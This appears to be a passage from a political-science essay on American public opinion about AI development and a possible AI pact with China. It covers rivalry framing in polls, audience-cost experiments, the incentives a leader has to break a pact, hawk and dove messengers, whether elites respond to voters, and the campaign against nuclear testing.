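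The poll had no control group, so the China questions may not have caused all of this change. Some people may have guessed what the pollster wanted, or reconsidered. Suppose another group had answered two questions about school meals instead, and its support for speed had risen from 19% to 24%. The China questions would then account for only 9 of the 14 points. The report also claims that 14% of Americans changed their opinion, but 14 points is only the net change.

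Despite these problems, the poll is useful for comparing groups, because everyone answered the same questions in the same order. Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 12 among Democrats and independents, a difference small enough that it could be chance. At least in May 2024, under a Democratic president, Democrats and independents listened to the argument about China too. It may divide the parties more now that Trump makes it so often. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed in the December Fox News poll, although majorities of both chose caution.

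Age made a bigger difference. The oldest voters supported limits most strongly at first but moved a long way, while Generation Z hardly moved, so the generations gave similar answers to the second question. Two later Fox News polls fit this pattern. When the alternative to caution was innovation, voters aged 65 and over were much more cautious than those under 30 (88% to 66%, as Fox News reported in May 2026). When the alternative was a lead over China, in December 2025, older voters were more likely than younger ones to choose speed, according to Balara. The polls asked different people different questions, but mentioning China seems to move older Americans towards speed more than younger ones.

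Rivalry framing appears to weaken support for limits in both parties without reversing it, as we would expect from Zaller's account of ambivalent voters. But the voters in this poll heard only one side, once, from a pollster. A second shift of the same size would have put speed ahead by 47% to 34%. Such a shift is far from inevitable, because repeating an argument usually has less and less effect, and supporters of limits would answer back in a real campaign. A president can repeat the argument for years, however, and no poll has tested the effect of that.

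### Why people want America to lead

Whether the argument would keep working depends partly on what people think they would lose if China led. In spring 2025 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader (38% and 72%).

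RAND's survey questions don't quite support its conclusion that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race America must win. Respondents could rate US leadership in AI highly without giving up anything for it, as most people would probably also do for clean rivers and good schools. The wording also matters. In a Pew Research Center survey a year later, only 43% of Americans called US leadership extremely or very important.

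RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after the researchers accounted for sex, education and age. But they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND took this to mean that many people want America to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, whereas their fear of Chinese leadership comes from their view of China in general. The first inference is less certain, since people who are enthusiastic about AI may have learned more about it as a result.

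If RAND is right, voters with these two motives need different answers. A voter who wants the benefits of AI might accept limits that preserved most of them, such as safety tests before release. A voter who distrusts China would want to know what stops China from cheating, and explaining how AI works would do little to reassure them.

### When people hear both sides

In ordinary politics, people hear both the argument about China and the replies to it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to reproduce this by giving respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking for a decision. Experts from both sides review the material. In July and August 2025, it consulted 1,202 adults on proposals that included an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international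 agency would enforce the ban.

One argument against the treaty, a version of rivalry framing, was that the United States could give its enemies the upper hand by restricting itself and its allies. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More respondents, between 74% and 81%, found each argument in favour convincing, including the argument that the risk of such weapons getting out of control was too high. In the end 74% favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

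Many of these people must have found the argument about enemies convincing and supported the treaty anyway. A poll that asked only whether the argument was convincing would have made the public look much more hawkish than it was. Asking only whether people favoured the treaty would also have been misleading, because some supporters had real doubts about it that a crisis could revive.

Support for an international ban had already fallen 7 points, from 81% in March 2024. If the earlier sample was of a similar size, that fall is too large to be explained by chance. Support for making some AI programs pass a government test before use barely changed over the same period, going from 81% to 79%. The consultation doesn't explain the difference, but Americans seem to have become slightly warier of an international ban and no warier of rules at home.

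The treaty question also differs from most of the trade-off questions because the treaty would bind other countries as well as the United States. Change Research asked voters only whether they would accept stricter American rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Someone who rejected limits on American companies because China would race ahead could consistently support limits that also applied to China.

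But such a person would have to believe that China would keep its side of the bargain. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. The share was 89% among baby boomers and older voters but only 30% in Generation Z. Opponents of a pact would probably do better by warning that China would cheat than by repeating that America must win. The Maryland proposal included an agency to enforce it, but a president who offered a pact with no way to check China's compliance would be relying on trust that most voters said they did not have.

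## What price would a leader pay for slowing down, racing or breaking a pact?

Chinese leaders have as much reason to doubt that an American president would keep an AI pact as Americans have to doubt that China would. A president could sign one and then let companies train forbidden models once it suited him. But if his own voters would turn against him for breaking his word, he has a reason to keep it, which might give China some reassurance.

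An audience cost is the domestic support a leader loses by making a public commitment and then breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He was writing about threats of war, and most later evidence also concerns threats. A pact on AI would be a promise to hold back, which voters may treat differently.

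### How a public threat becomes believable

In a crisis, a threat alone is weak evidence that a leader will fight, because a leader who never would can make the same threat. Fearon's answer was that a public threat changes the leader's own incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would be 3 points worse off if he gave up a disputed island and 6 points worse off if he fought for it. He would rather give it up, and a rival who knows this can ignore his private warnings. He then promises on television never to surrender the island. If breaking that promise would lose him enough support to leave him another 4 points worse off, giving up would now leave him 7 points worse off, and he would prefer to fight. A rival who understands this may let him keep the island.

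Fearon modelled such crises as a war of attrition. Each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down becomes worse for him the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who is bluffing will want to back down early, so a leader who holds out gives the other some evidence that he isn't bluffing.

All this depends on voters imposing the cost. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, stresses that Fearon assumed they would, without explaining why, and then studied what followed. Fearon also did not prove that democracies make more believable threats; he offered this only as a plausible working hypothesis.

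Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases. If they are large, leaders will foresee them and avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the record will contain few leaders whom voters punished. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to estimate the costs anyway in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, but they note that some researchers call them the "dark matter" of political science.

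### What voters punish in experiments

A survey can get around this problem by inventing the broken threat. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's handling of an imaginary crisis in which one country invaded another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion went ahead. The invaded country got no American help in either version, but *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) reports that disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

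Tomz also asked people for their reasons, and 72% based their disapproval on the president saying one thing and doing another, according to Levy, McKoy and colleagues in *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015). The figure falls to 61% when it excludes those who thought him incompetent because he had apparently misread the situation.

In a similar experiment published in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a larger gap of about 22 points. But they also let the president explain himself. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports that the audience cost shrank dramatically when he could point to new information that made backing down sensible.

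In Fearon's model, leaders gradually raise the penalty for backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found no sign that a show of force before the fighting added to this penalty, which grew only when the president backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz also did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president in a real crisis would have to weigh the two, and voters who dislike a broken threat may dislike a war more.

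Another difficulty is that the two groups in these experiments read about presidents who differed in more than consistency, since one had threatened war and the other had not. In Chaudoin's example, a hawk may disapprove of the empty threat because he wanted military action, and a dove because she disliked the threat. Both would count towards the 16 points, though neither objected to the president breaking his word.

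Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the penalty for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost", the penalty for threatening force at all. In an invented example, 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, but approval drops to 54% once he makes a threat and to 44% when he fails to carry it out. The usual experiment would measure an audience cost of 16 points, combining 6 for belligerence with 10 for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who a leader's supporters are.

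Nicholas Sambanis and a co-author argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) that much of the measured penalty is instead for seeming incompetent. A president who threatens an invader and then backs down appears to have misjudged the crisis, whatever people think about keeping promises. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), Sambanis's co-author applied the argument to North Korea, which had shown very little sign of taking American threats seriously and had continued its nuclear programme.

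These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI pact. If voters dislike inconsistency, any president who breaks the pact will lose support. If they dislike incompetence, a president who breaks it for a good reason may lose very little support, while one who keeps it could still lose support for trusting a government that cheated.

Just as leaders can incur a belligerence cost for threatening war, a president could incur a penalty for racing on AI without having promised anything. The polls suggest this is possible, since most Americans prefer caution to speed. But the people who object to threats of war may not be those who object to military AI. The nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* found that people with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People who opposed lethal autonomous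 weapons on principle were no less supportive of military AI overall. A president could therefore expand military AI without necessarily offending voters who care about international law.

### What leaders did in real crises

Snyder and Borghard doubted that voters behave outside a survey as they do in one. Everyone who takes the survey is told about the broken threat, whereas outside it the threat may get little news coverage. The two researchers reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states and found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant part.

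One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to break. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying when or how they will act. If they back down, they can argue that the rival did not do exactly what they warned against, or that a minor gesture, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried out the threat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending Nicaragua fighter aircraft after all.

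Voters also seemed to care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that had opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898, for example, Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic letters, which appeared to commit him to standing firm. But news of the French advance had already outraged the British public, so he would have lost support by giving way even if he had kept the letters secret.

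To test the theory fairly, Snyder and Borghard looked for crises where it should have held. The 1956 Suez crisis had the clearest ultimatum they could find, but they concluded that the public did not punish the leader who backed down.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to Slantchev, who disputes much of it, Trachtenberg argued that in crises between great powers, democratic leaders did not create audience costs on purpose, their opponents ignored these costs when they did arise, and other factors better explained how the crises ended.

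Slantchev accepts that leaders try to avoid committing themselves, but he thinks this supports Fearon's case. Leaders would have no need for vague threats and secret talks if breaking a clear commitment did them no harm. He also argues that they cannot always avoid commitment. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, negotiated secretly with China over their border for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The public outcry made concessions politically impossible. In Slantchev's view, China concluded that Nehru could not compromise, and attacked in 1962. He complains that Trachtenberg left this crisis out, but the omission was probably deliberate. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* quote Trachtenberg as limiting his study to crises that ended without war.

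The Indian case supports Fearon's claim that voters can tie a leader's hands and that a rival can notice. It also shows that the rival may respond with force instead of concessions, as China did when Nehru could no longer compromise.

The historical evidence is strongest against the idea that leaders routinely use audience costs as a tool. It is weaker evidence about how voters would react if a leader broke a clear promise, because leaders make so few of them. Governments are therefore likely to prefer loose wording in an AI pact. Voters could hardly tell whether a president had broken a promise that humans will "remain in control" of AI, but a newspaper could report that he had broken a promise not to train models above a stated amount of computing power.

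### When the promise is to hold back

Levy and colleagues directly tested a promise of restraint. They note that Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then led it into the war. If voters value consistency, such a leader should also lose support, even though he did more than he promised rather than less.

They used a crisis like Tomz's and divided about 2,200 people at random into six groups:

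| What the president said at first | What he then did | Explanation for changing course | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | – | 369 |
| The US will stay out | Sent forces ("backing in") | None | 372 |
| The US will stay out | Sent forces | New information | 370 |
| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Stayed out ("backing out") | None | 372 |
| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Stayed out | New information | 378 |
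| The US will send forces if the attack continues | Sent forces | – | 365 |

The president lost support in both cases of inconsistency, but he lost more by backing out of a threat than by entering a war he had said he would stay out of. New information reduced both losses. It helped more when he backed out, and people then rewarded him for changing course. When people punished inconsistency, an important reason was concern that other countries would no longer believe American promises.

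Breaking an AI pact resembles backing in, because the president would be doing something he had promised not to do. The experiment therefore suggests that voters would punish him, though less than they would for making an empty threat. Citing new information would help him somewhat, and he could easily claim that intelligence agencies had found China cheating, whether or not they had.

A president who has vowed to win the AI race faces a different problem if he wants to slow down, because he would be backing out of a promise to act. Voters normally punish that kind of inconsistency more harshly, but new information completely removed the penalty for it. He could say that an AI system had recently done something his advisers had thought impossible. The comparison with threats of war is loose, because a vow to win a race is vaguer and voters may not remember it as a promise.

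Chaudoin ran an experiment on written agreements between countries. In May and June 2012, he asked Americans to judge an imaginary leader's decision on whether to put up trade barriers. Everyone read arguments for and against the barriers, but the argument against varied at random. Some people read that the barriers would break an existing international agreement. Later in the survey, he asked respondents about their own views on trade.

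In the sample as a whole, approval fell significantly when people learned that the leader had broken an agreement, but this effect came from people with no opinion on trade policy. Supporters and opponents of free trade reacted much less. A worker whose job depends on a tariff is unlikely to turn against it just because it violates a treaty, and a committed free-trader already opposed it.

The experiment itself could have influenced the opinions people gave later in the survey. Chaudoin therefore ran a second survey in which he encouraged people to think one way or the other about trade instead of asking their views, and the results were similar. Another follow-up compared reasons for opposing a policy that broke a treaty. The risk of foreign retaliation and a dislike of law-breaking both moved opinion more than the leader's inconsistency did.

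He found a similar pattern in Kenya. The country joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later began proceedings against six politicians over violence around the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the Nyanza region were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44% in the Central region. Kenya's promise to the court applied to both regions, but the politicians were popular in some parts of the country and disliked in others.

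Applied to AI, Chaudoin's result means that signing a pact would change fewer minds about breaking it than one might expect. Voters who want limits on AI would oppose a breach because it loosens those limits, and voters who want speed would welcome it. The broken promise itself would matter mainly to people without a firm view. There may be quite a few of them, since many Americans took no side on whether the country must help its AI companies win.

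A pact would probably be best protected if it covered something that voters already wanted to limit and wanted other countries to help regulate. The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that, on average, people preferred international to national regulation of AI. The preference was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and stronger for military AI. But respondents chose between sets of rules, so the study cannot show how many would abandon a leader who broke them.

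### When would a leader break an AI pact?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on audience costs for AI. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closest. It reports three survey experiments on how much independence Americans would allow military machines, and it also measures how much people blamed a drone's operators when a mistake killed civilians. Blaming an operator for an accident is very different from punishing a president for breaking an agreement, so these results cannot be used to estimate audience costs for AI.

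A direct test would be fairly simple to design. One group could read that a president had allowed a company to train a very powerful model, and a second that he had done so after signing a pact against it. A third could read that he had broken the pact because he said China had broken it first, and a fourth that he had kept his word while China cheated. The difference between the first two groups would show how much signing the pact changed voters' judgment of the president, and the other two would show how voters judge him when they suspect the rival of cheating.

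Until someone runs such a test, an invented example can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that breaking a pact in secret would gain a leader 5, perhaps through a military advantage or a stronger economy before an election. If voters found out, he would lose support worth 8. He breaks the pact if his gain is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss:

gain > chance that voters find out × support lost

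With a 50% chance of exposure, the leader expects to lose 4 and gain 5 by cheating, so he cheats. With a 70% chance, he expects to lose 5.6, so he keeps his word. The dividing line is 62.5%, where the expected loss equals the gain. Voters are equally angry about cheating in both cases and differ only in how likely they are to hear of it.

Voters will usually need someone to tell them that a leader has broken a pact. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy is going. AI is harder to report on than many other subjects. A journalist can film troops crossing a border, but a company could train a forbidden model inside a data centre that also does permitted work, so reporters would depend on inspectors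 or employees who were willing to talk. The president's supporters might then dismiss the story, as partisans disagreed about the death toll in Iraq.

The loss of 8 can change, as can the chance of exposure. If the president can halve the loss to 4 by claiming that new information forced him to break the pact, he will break it even if he is certain to be found out, because the gain is still 5. Better inspection of American data centres could not stop him in that case, but inspection of Chinese data centres might, because a credible report that China was complying would take away his excuse.

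A signature could still deter a leader from racing even if, as Chaudoin found, it moves only undecided voters. Suppose that 6 of the 8 points come from people who dislike racing whether or not there is a pact, and the other 2 from undecided voters who dislike the broken promise. A leader with a 70% chance of exposure would expect to lose 4.2 points by racing without a pact and 5.6 by racing with one. In this example, the smaller loss would not stop him from racing, but the larger one would.

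A leader who keeps the pact can also lose support if the other side cheats and voters conclude that he let it happen. Some evidence for this comes from Gallup, which found that Americans' support for their military developing AI weapons depended on whether other nations developed them first. Voters who had supported restraint could therefore change their minds if they learned that China had abandoned it, and they might blame the president who had asked them to trust the agreement.

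Suppose the leader would lose 6 if he were seen to have been cheated, and he thinks there is a 30% chance of this. Keeping the pact then carries an expected loss of 1.8. If he breaks it, he gains 5 and avoids this risk, so cheating is worth 6.8 to him. The table shows how likely exposure must be for him to keep the pact.

| Situation | Value of breaking the pact | Support lost if voters find out | Chance of exposure needed for the pact to hold |
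|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 8 | Above 62.5% |
| New information gives him an excuse | 5 | 4 | None is high enough |
| Voters would blame him if the rival cheated | 6.8 | 8 | Above 85% |

In the last case, a 70% chance of exposure is no longer enough. Inspections in both countries would make American breaches more likely to be exposed and give the president a better chance of catching Chinese cheating early. He could then leave the pact openly, with evidence, before voters learned from someone else that he had been fooled.

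A president who expects voters to punish him if China cheats on a pact, and who cannot check what China is doing, may also prefer not to offer one at all. In November 2026, voters who disliked racing could not accuse either government of breaking a limit on AI development, because neither had promised one.

### Why restraint costs a hawk less

The example so far uses the same numbers for every leader, but voters are likely to judge a pact partly by who proposes it. An against-type messenger is someone who argues against the position people expect them to hold, such as a hawk who backs an arms agreement. The standard case is Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communism, as they might have accused a president with a less anti-communist record.

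Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) examines whether hawks or doves are better able to make peace with a rival. Any offer to cooperate is risky because the rival may accept the concession and give nothing back. Voters cannot easily judge that risk, so they look at who is taking it. Schultz argued that hawks are better placed at home to begin cooperation.

A hypothetical calculation shows why voters might reasonably trust a hawk more. Suppose they think there is an even chance that China would honour an AI pact. A dove would propose one 90% of the time if China were trustworthy and 70% of the time if it were not, because he wants an agreement so badly. A hawk would also propose one 90% of the time if China were trustworthy, but only 10% of the time if it were not. Voters should then raise their estimate of the chance that China will comply from 50% to only 56% if the dove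 announces a pact, but to 90% if the hawk does.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a pact if China is trustworthy | 90% | 90% |
| Proposes a pact if China is not trustworthy | 70% | 10% |
| Voters' estimate that China will comply, after the proposal | 90 ÷ (90 + 70) = 56% | 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90% |

In survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that hawks lose less support at home than doves do for seeking better relations with an enemy. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it. They also tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which many voters like in a leader. Hawks kept this advantage whether or not the effort succeeded. This suggests that if an AI pact failed, for instance because the other side cheated, a hawk would lose less support than a dove.

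Experiments are especially useful here because the historical record could be misleading. Hawks rarely offer concessions and may do so at unusually good moments, so their agreements might look popular because of the circumstances rather than the leader's reputation. Mattes and Weeks avoided this problem by varying the leader's reputation while keeping the situation the same.

Presidents also have to satisfy Congress. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which usually means winning over some of the president's opponents. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that doves make larger concessions than hawks to win these votes on arms control, often by agreeing to spend more on defence than they otherwise would. To win approval for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, President Barack Obama promised to spend more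 than $80 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear weapons facilities. The Senate approved the treaty in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. It had approved Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The treaties and the times were very different, so the two votes illustrate the argument but don't prove it.

A dovish president might therefore have to win support for an AI treaty by spending more on military AI or tightening chip controls on China. Either concession could make the pact less valuable to China, or even make China less willing to sign. The president could instead make an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval, but a successor could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

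### A hawkish president and the company heads

A president who had spent years insisting that America must win the AI race would be a powerful against-type messenger for mutual restraint. Republican voters, who care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI and trust China less, would probably see a Democratic president's pact as typical Democratic policy. A Republican hawk could tell them that he shared their distrust of China and had therefore insisted on inspections. Democrats would have less reason to object, since more of them already favour working with other countries, although some might oppose anything he signed.

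But although restraint is less politically risky for a hawk, the beliefs that would make voters trust his pact also make him unlikely to propose one. Donald Trump, for example, held talks with China in 2026 while opposing "globalist regulation", and his voters had not yet seen him ask for limits on AI development. A hawk who proposes a pact can also lose his reputation as a hawk. Other hawks may accuse him of changing sides, and if voters believe them, they will judge his pact as they would a dove's. This risk is greater when many rivals in his own party want to replace him.

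The heads of AI companies who asked for a slower pace in 2026 also seemed to take an unexpected position. People expect a business to oppose limits on its product, so a chief executive who asks for them might be more convincing than a campaigner who always has. But this works only if the request appears to go against the company's interests, and many Americans suspect AI companies of proposing rules for their own benefit. A large company can benefit, for instance, from rules that it can cope with but that would hurt smaller competitors.

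Only governments can agree to mutual restraint between states, so even a convincing company executive could not do what a president can. But executives can change the political consequences a president faces, because their warnings may make voters angrier about racing or give him new information to cite when he slows down.

Voters also cannot remove an executive who promises to slow down and then speeds up. Customers might leave and employees might resign, as some have done over safety. But investors, who have the most direct power over a chief executive, may be glad that the company is moving faster and could reward him for breaking his promise.

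## Do governments act on public opinion about arms and technology?

The fourth condition for mutual restraint depends on responsiveness, the degree to which policy or politicians' positions change because public opinion does. A president can know that most voters want limits on AI and still do nothing. Scholars who held the Almond–Lippmann view thought foreign policy responded very little to public opinion. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1966 that foreign affairs were too distant from most people's lives for public pressure to have much effect. Singer (2024) rejects this argument in *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on emerging military technology, but notes that it may seem especially strong when few voters understand the technology.

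Page and Shapiro had already found evidence against Wildavsky in 1983. When American opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. But this doesn't show that voters caused the policy changes. Suppose support for testing AI models rises and Congress requires tests a year later. Congress may have obeyed the voters, or a president who had already decided on the law may have spent that year persuading them. A serious accident may have alarmed both voters and legislators, or companies that wanted the law may have lobbied Congress while advertising to the public.

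Checking whether opinion or policy changed first only partly settles which influenced the other. A president who expects an outcry may act before the polls shift, so policy would change first even though he was responding to voters.

### Putting the decision to politicians

An experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers control what participants are told about public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) gave a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some had escaped back into Lebanon. The government was considering an attack on their bases, and its security advisers disagreed. In half the scenarios, over 75% of voters wanted the attack and citizens were demonstrating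 for it. In the other half, over 75% opposed it and citizens were demonstrating against it.

Support for the attack was 16 percentage points higher among politicians who read that the public was in favour. The participants also expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage.

The study's *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"* reports that the researchers found contact details for 288 current and former Knesset members, and 87 answered. Of those who answered, about a quarter were still in the Knesset and 43% had served as a minister or deputy minister. With so few participants, a 16-point gap on its own could be due to chance.

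Other studies have also found that public opinion affects elites' views on foreign policy. In 2022 Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia published an experiment in which they asked British members of parliament (MPs) about military patrols in the South China Sea. Support was 19 points higher among MPs who learned that the public backed the patrols, according to Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*. They also cite a 15-point effect among American military officers considering an operation in Somalia, and an effect of public opinion on American foreign-policy practitioners' views of sanctions against Russia. The sanctions study, Peez and Bethke's *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data.

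Smetana and colleagues tested a harder case, the use of nuclear weapons. They surveyed 103 British MPs, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones, and asked each to imagine advising the president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of troops in an attack that included nerve gas. Participants had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike, and read either that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response or that 81% opposed it.

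| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public in favour | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 23 |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 16 |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | 16 |

The result for MPs narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because so few MPs took part. Even if the effect is real and public opinion swayed some MPs, about two-thirds did not say they were likely to recommend a strike that 81% of the public wanted.

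In the scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion mattered less. The increases were only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically clear only among British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that the strategic demands of answering a nuclear attack may outweigh domestic politics. If leaders think about AI in the same way, voters who favour restraint would have less influence after a rival does something alarming, which is when they would need it most.

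In another scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons and India was deciding how to respond. Between 58% and 64% of participants thought India's leader would probably want nuclear retaliation when the Indian public opposed it, compared with 77% to 83% when the public favoured it. Officials therefore use another country's public opinion to predict what its government will do. American public support for an AI pact could similarly make an American promise more believable abroad, even if the president ignored the polls.

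These experiments probably overstate how responsive politicians are at work. The participants lost nothing by changing their advice, and the researchers showed them a clear majority opinion on the exact question they had to decide. In real polls on AI, the size of the majority varies widely with the wording, so a president who dislikes one result can usually find a different one.

Voters can also influence policy by choosing politicians who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary parties or candidates with randomly varied positions and backgrounds. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. But participants read exactly where each party or candidate stood. Voters cannot choose a candidate for a position they don't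 know about, and many Republicans did not know their own president's position on AI.

### What politicians think voters want

Researchers told the politicians in these experiments what the public wanted, but in practice politicians often misjudge it. In a study published in 2018, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys of thousands of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were on issues such as gun control, and Republicans overestimated it most. Broockman and Skovron suggested that this may be because conservative voters contacted politicians more often.

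Foreign-policy professionals make a different mistake. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared what 4,852 of them believed about public opinion with the answers of 13,687 American adults between 2004 and 2024. The professionals included officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists. On 24 questions, their estimates had almost no correlation (0.06) with the public's answers.

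Most of the professionals' errors overstated how isolationist Americans were. They underestimated public support for trade, alliances and international institutions. Even those who favoured an internationalist policy underestimated how many voters agreed with them. In an experiment about a war in Africa, an endorsement from NATO raised public support for American intervention by 19 points, but the professionals' estimates of that support rose by only 4.

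Officials who hold this stereotype may reject an AI agreement that voters would accept. They may also underestimate how far the support of allies would reassure people. But some officials who seem to misread public opinion may be predicting how it will change. Kertzer and colleagues cite research on Somalia in 1993, when President Bill Clinton's officials withdrew American troops because they presumed the public would turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed more willingness to stay than the White House assumed, but nobody can know whether that willingness would have lasted through another year of casualties. An adviser who warns that an AI pact would be unpopular may likewise be thinking of public opinion after the attack advertisements that would follow it.

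### Business, experts and insiders

*Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) compared the views of government officials with those of business leaders, labour leaders, experts and the general public, using Chicago Council on Foreign Relations surveys from 1974 to 2002. Internationally minded business leaders appeared to have the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts, whose views business may also have shaped. Labour had a smaller effect. The public had considerably less influence than business or experts, except under particular conditions.

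A hypothetical example shows why Jacobs and Page had to study all these groups together. Suppose a government faces ten decisions and follows business leaders on every one. If the public happens to agree with business on eight of them, voters get what they want 80% of the time without having any influence. Researchers can tell whom the government is following only from the two decisions on which the public and business disagree.

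Jacobs and Page's method has weaknesses, too. Business leaders and officials may agree because they went to the same universities and read the same newspapers, not because one group persuaded the other. The study also compared what people told interviewers they wanted, not what governments did, so it could miss cases in which officials disagreed with voters but were afraid to act on their own views. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a poll majority as a measure of public power. Business leaders with strong views on AI also have direct access to the president, as the guest list for the White House accord showed.

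Elizabeth Saunders, who worked on the nine-issue study of elite cues, goes further in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that decisions about war are mainly a bargain between a leader and other elites, especially legislators, military commanders and senior officials. Most voters leave foreign policy to these elites and pay attention when some of them raise the alarm. A president therefore tries to keep the insiders quiet, for instance by funding a programme they favour or giving them a say in how he fights the war.

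Public opinion still matters, because a general's threat to criticise the president would be much less effective if no voters were listening. But insiders can decide which of the public's worries become a political problem. On Saunders's account, a president who broke an AI pact might escape punishment if the defence secretary, the intelligence agencies and congressional leaders all supported him. A president who signed one could be in trouble if they told voters it was dangerous, even if the voters had liked the idea beforehand.

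Saunders's theory is about the use of force, and AI policy involves more outsiders. Company employees, for example, could alert the public even if every official kept quiet.

### The campaign against nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear testing is probably the closest historical parallel to a public demand for restraint on AI. People feared an invisible danger that few understood, experts disagreed about its size, and the United States was competing with a rival it did not trust. The campaign ended in a treaty, but leaders shaped public opinion at some points and responded to it at others.

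The movement against nuclear testing began with an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew later died. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Parents could understand this danger without knowing anything about missiles. In 1957 activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned for an end to testing.

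At this stage, citizens and scientists were putting pressure on a reluctant government. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower, so the pressure did not come through elections in any simple way. But Eisenhower worried about opinion at home and abroad, and some of his scientific advisers came to believe that inspectors could detect cheating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated.

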